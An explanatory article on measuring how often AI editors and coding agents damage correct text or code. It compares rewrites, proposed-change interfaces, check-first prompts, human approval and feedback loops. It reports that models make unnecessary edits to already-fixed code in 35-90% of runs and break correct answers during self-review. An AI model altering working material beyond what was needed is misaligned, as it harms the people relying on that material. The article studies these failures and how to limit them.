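To measure the damage rate, a test has to include inputs known to be correct, such as proofread pages or programs that pass thorough tests. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, built such a test from 200 real bug reports by applying the developers' fix before the coding agent started work. The right response was to leave the code alone, apart from tests and documentation. Five models made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases. In a similar test with 50 runs per model, *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found unnecessary edits in 60% to 90% of runs. Both tests counted any edit to working code, so these figures are higher than the share of programs the models broke.

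The test also needs enough correct inputs. An editor that leaves all 20 correct inputs in a test intact could still have a damage rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. If 95% of the real inputs are correct and the editor repairs 60% of the faulty ones, its damage rate has to be below about 3.2% for it to repair more inputs than it damages. Confirming that would take roughly 95 correct inputs, all left intact.

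The test should also compare each input before and after editing, because totals alone don't show how many answers the editor spoiled and how many it fixed. Reitich discusses a published experiment in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 math problems, and the number of correct answers fell from 191 to 183. GPT-4 may have spoiled 8 answers and fixed none, or spoiled 17 and fixed all 9 that were wrong. Someone hoping to improve the reviewing step would need to know which of these happened.

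The test should use the same prompt and supporting material that people will use. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also contained material written by another model, it broke 100. A request for restraint can work with one model and not another. The preservation clause that Zhu and colleagues tested made repairs smaller in every combination they tried. But when Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *PAFT*, added "with the minimal change" to the prompt of a 6.7-billion-parameter model, its successful repairs changed an average of 149 characters, up from 143. The model repaired more bugs with the phrase, so the two averages cover different sets of bugs.

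Rates measured on one mix of inputs may not apply to another. Reitich found that a single pair of rates predicted results well for an even mix of arithmetic problems at five levels of difficulty. For problems of only one level, predictions from that pair were off by 7 percentage points on average, compared with about 4 when each level had its own rates. An archive should therefore measure clean and noisy pages separately, and repeat the test if it changes its scanning software.

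Once the rates are known, choosing a model is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a large model repairs 70% of faulty inputs and damages 8% of correct ones, while a small model repairs 40% and damages 1%. With repairs and damage weighted equally, these are the net gains per 1,000 inputs:

| Share of inputs that are faulty | Large model | Small model | No editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −72 | −6 | 0 |
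| 5% | −41 | +11 | 0 |
| 50% | +310 | +195 | 0 |

In this invented example, the small model is the better choice when between about 2% and 19% of the inputs contain errors. Above that range the large model is better, and below it, it is best to use neither. In practice a large model may be better both at fixing errors and at leaving correct text alone, as several were in the tests of scanned text. Still, a ranking based on essays full of errors can't show which model to use on a nearly clean document.

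### Rewrites, proposed changes and checking first

The simplest arrangement is to have the model return a complete new version. This works with any chatbot, but every part of the text can change, including parts the model was supposed to copy. Software can then compare the two versions and restore some of the original wording. *Rewrite, Then Veto* (2026) describes such a filter for scanned text, which accepts or rejects each block of changes separately. The filter needs only the original and the rewrite, so it can work with a commercial model.

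Alternatively, the model can return a list of proposed changes, each with the original words and their replacement. InkSync, an experimental text editor described in *Beyond the Chat* (2023), displays each proposal in the document, where the user can accept or dismiss it. The software discards any proposal whose quoted original doesn't appear in the document, and text outside the proposals can't change.

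In one study, 52 people customized sales emails with help from GPT-4. They edited faster when suggestions appeared in the document than when replies appeared in a chat window, and they rated the suggestions in the document easier to integrate (4.3 against 3.2 out of 5). Emails edited this way also had slightly fewer errors left, but that difference could be due to chance.

A developer choosing between the two formats should measure the damage rate for both, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rates show that smaller proposals aren't always safer.

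The third arrangement is to check for an error before editing, as *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) does for speech transcripts. Gloaguen and colleagues tested several ways of asking for such a check. The table shows how often two models correctly left the already repaired code alone:

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to resolve the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
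| Reproduce the bug, then address it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or make no change if there is nothing to fix | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Asking for a check helped only when the prompt also said that making no change was acceptable. More reasoning made no significant difference for GPT-5.4 mini.

The last prompt didn't noticeably reduce the number of ordinary bugs the models repaired, but it made them more likely to wrongly leave the code alone when an earlier patch had failed to fix the bug. On 150 such cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made this mistake 71% of the time with only the bug report and 81% with the last prompt. For GPT-5.4 mini, the rate rose from 77% to 94%. A test set for this kind of prompt should therefore include half-repaired inputs as well as correct ones.

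Having a model check its answer repeatedly may not make up for poor judgment. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) had models judge each of their own answers nine times and compared three rules, which were to revise if any, most or all of the judgments were negative. Requiring more negative judgments protected more correct answers but caught fewer wrong ones, and under every rule the models broke more answers than they fixed.

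### How much human approval helps

Asking a person to approve each change lowers the damage rate only if that person notices the bad ones. A second *InkSync* study tested this by having GPT-4 propose false information about travel destinations. The 35 participants kept out only 23% of the false suggestions. When the software marked suggestions that added new information and offered search queries for checking them, participants kept out 44%. They used the version with warnings second, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

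If reviewers caught needless edits at the same rates, a damage rate of 10% would fall to about 7.7% without warnings and 5.7% with them. Facts about an unfamiliar country are probably harder to judge than changes to one's own essay, and the participants had only five minutes for each email. Still, an approval button doesn't remove most of the risk by itself.

Approving a model's edits also takes time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes two randomized trials at Meta, where a model drafted code changes in response to reviewers' comments. When reviewers could see the drafts, reviews took over 5% longer, because reviewers felt responsible for checking the model's code as well as their colleague's. Meta then collapsed the drafts for reviewers but left them visible to the programmer who had written the code. The slowdown disappeared,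 and programmers applied about as many drafts as before. The person who will use a change may often be the best one to approve it.

Much of the effort of reviewing edits goes into changes that turn out to be fine. On the programming site Stack Overflow, reviewers accept about 84% of the edits that users suggest, according to *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026), which proposes sending mainly the risky ones to reviewers. These edits differ from a model's, and an accepted edit isn't always a good one, but the same approach could work for a model's edits. A spelling correction might need only a glance, while a changed number or a deleted *not* deserves a careful look.

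The number of changed lines is a poor guide to which changes need attention. Yang and colleagues had three annotators choose between pairs of working repairs for 50 bugs, with instructions to avoid unnecessary modifications. The number of changed characters matched their choices well. Where the two measures conflicted, the number of changed lines predicted their choices little better than chance. The annotators weren't timed, so the study doesn't show how much reviewing time a smaller edit saves.

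### Sending a revision back with measurements

Software can also check a revision against a limit and return it to the model with the exact discrepancy. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well 19 models respond to such feedback. One task was to reach an exact word count while keeping certain phrases. Others required particular words in particular places, or a set number of sentences without forbidden words. After each draft, the software listed every remaining violation, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix them all.

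Average success ranged from 17% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99%. Larger models in the main Qwen3 series did better, reaching 56% at 32B parameters. But Llama 3.1 8B scored 76%, slightly ahead of the 70B version at 73%. Llama 8B also beat three other small models when they started from the same drafts, so its advantage didn't come only from writing better first drafts.

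Depending on the task, 79% to 90% of the failed runs repeated an earlier draft word for word. Deleting the earlier conversation often got a model out of the loop but rarely led to success. For Llama 8B, it raised the share of next drafts that were new by 42 percentage points, but final success rose by only 11 points. If a draft repeats, switching models or keeping the original is probably better than sending the same feedback again.

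For an editor, the feedback might be "You changed 14 words, and the limit is 5." The leading models could probably meet such a limit, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test one. A limit also doesn't ensure that the model keeps the right changes.

### Four different users

A language teacher usually wants minimal edits and has reason to weight damage heavily. A suitable arrangement is for the model to propose changes that the teacher approves before the student sees anything. The model could also comment instead of correcting. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a randomized trial in a large undergraduate course, where teaching assistants could accept, edit or dismiss a model's suggested feedback on essays. Students who received feedback prepared this way wrote better final drafts. The assistants still had to add specific hints where a student was nearly right, because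 the model's comments were often too general.

Because no one can approve millions of changes by hand, an archive can measure the error rate on a sample of each collection, send only the noisier pages to a model, and filter the results automatically. Careful instructions are not enough, even when combined with other limits. Gómez Rey and colleagues used them and gave their model only one paragraph at a time to limit invented text, but it still did harm. If the corrected text is for searching, the archive can index it alongside the original. At worst, a needless correction then adds a false match, and searches can still find the word that was printed. Historians who quote from the collection should still see the original transcription and the scan.

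Programmers can use tests to reject many bad edits with little effort. The prompt should ask the model to reproduce the bug, allow it to make no change, and tell it to preserve the existing code. These instructions matter most for automated maintenance, since Gloaguen and colleagues cite earlier research in which up to 49% of bug reports were duplicates. The programmer still has to read the changes, because a repair can alter behavior that no test covers.

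A writer who wants a fluent rewrite should ask for one. Limits on rephrasing would get in the way, and most of the changes that would annoy a teacher do this writer no harm. The serious risk is a change in meaning, so the writer should mainly check names, numbers, negations and commitments. A model can help by marking changes that add information. In *InkSync*, GPT-4's labels for such changes agreed with a manual check in 97.5% of 200 cases. The writer should also keep the first draft and compare each new version with it, since Laban and colleagues found that damage grows with the length of the document and the number of edits.
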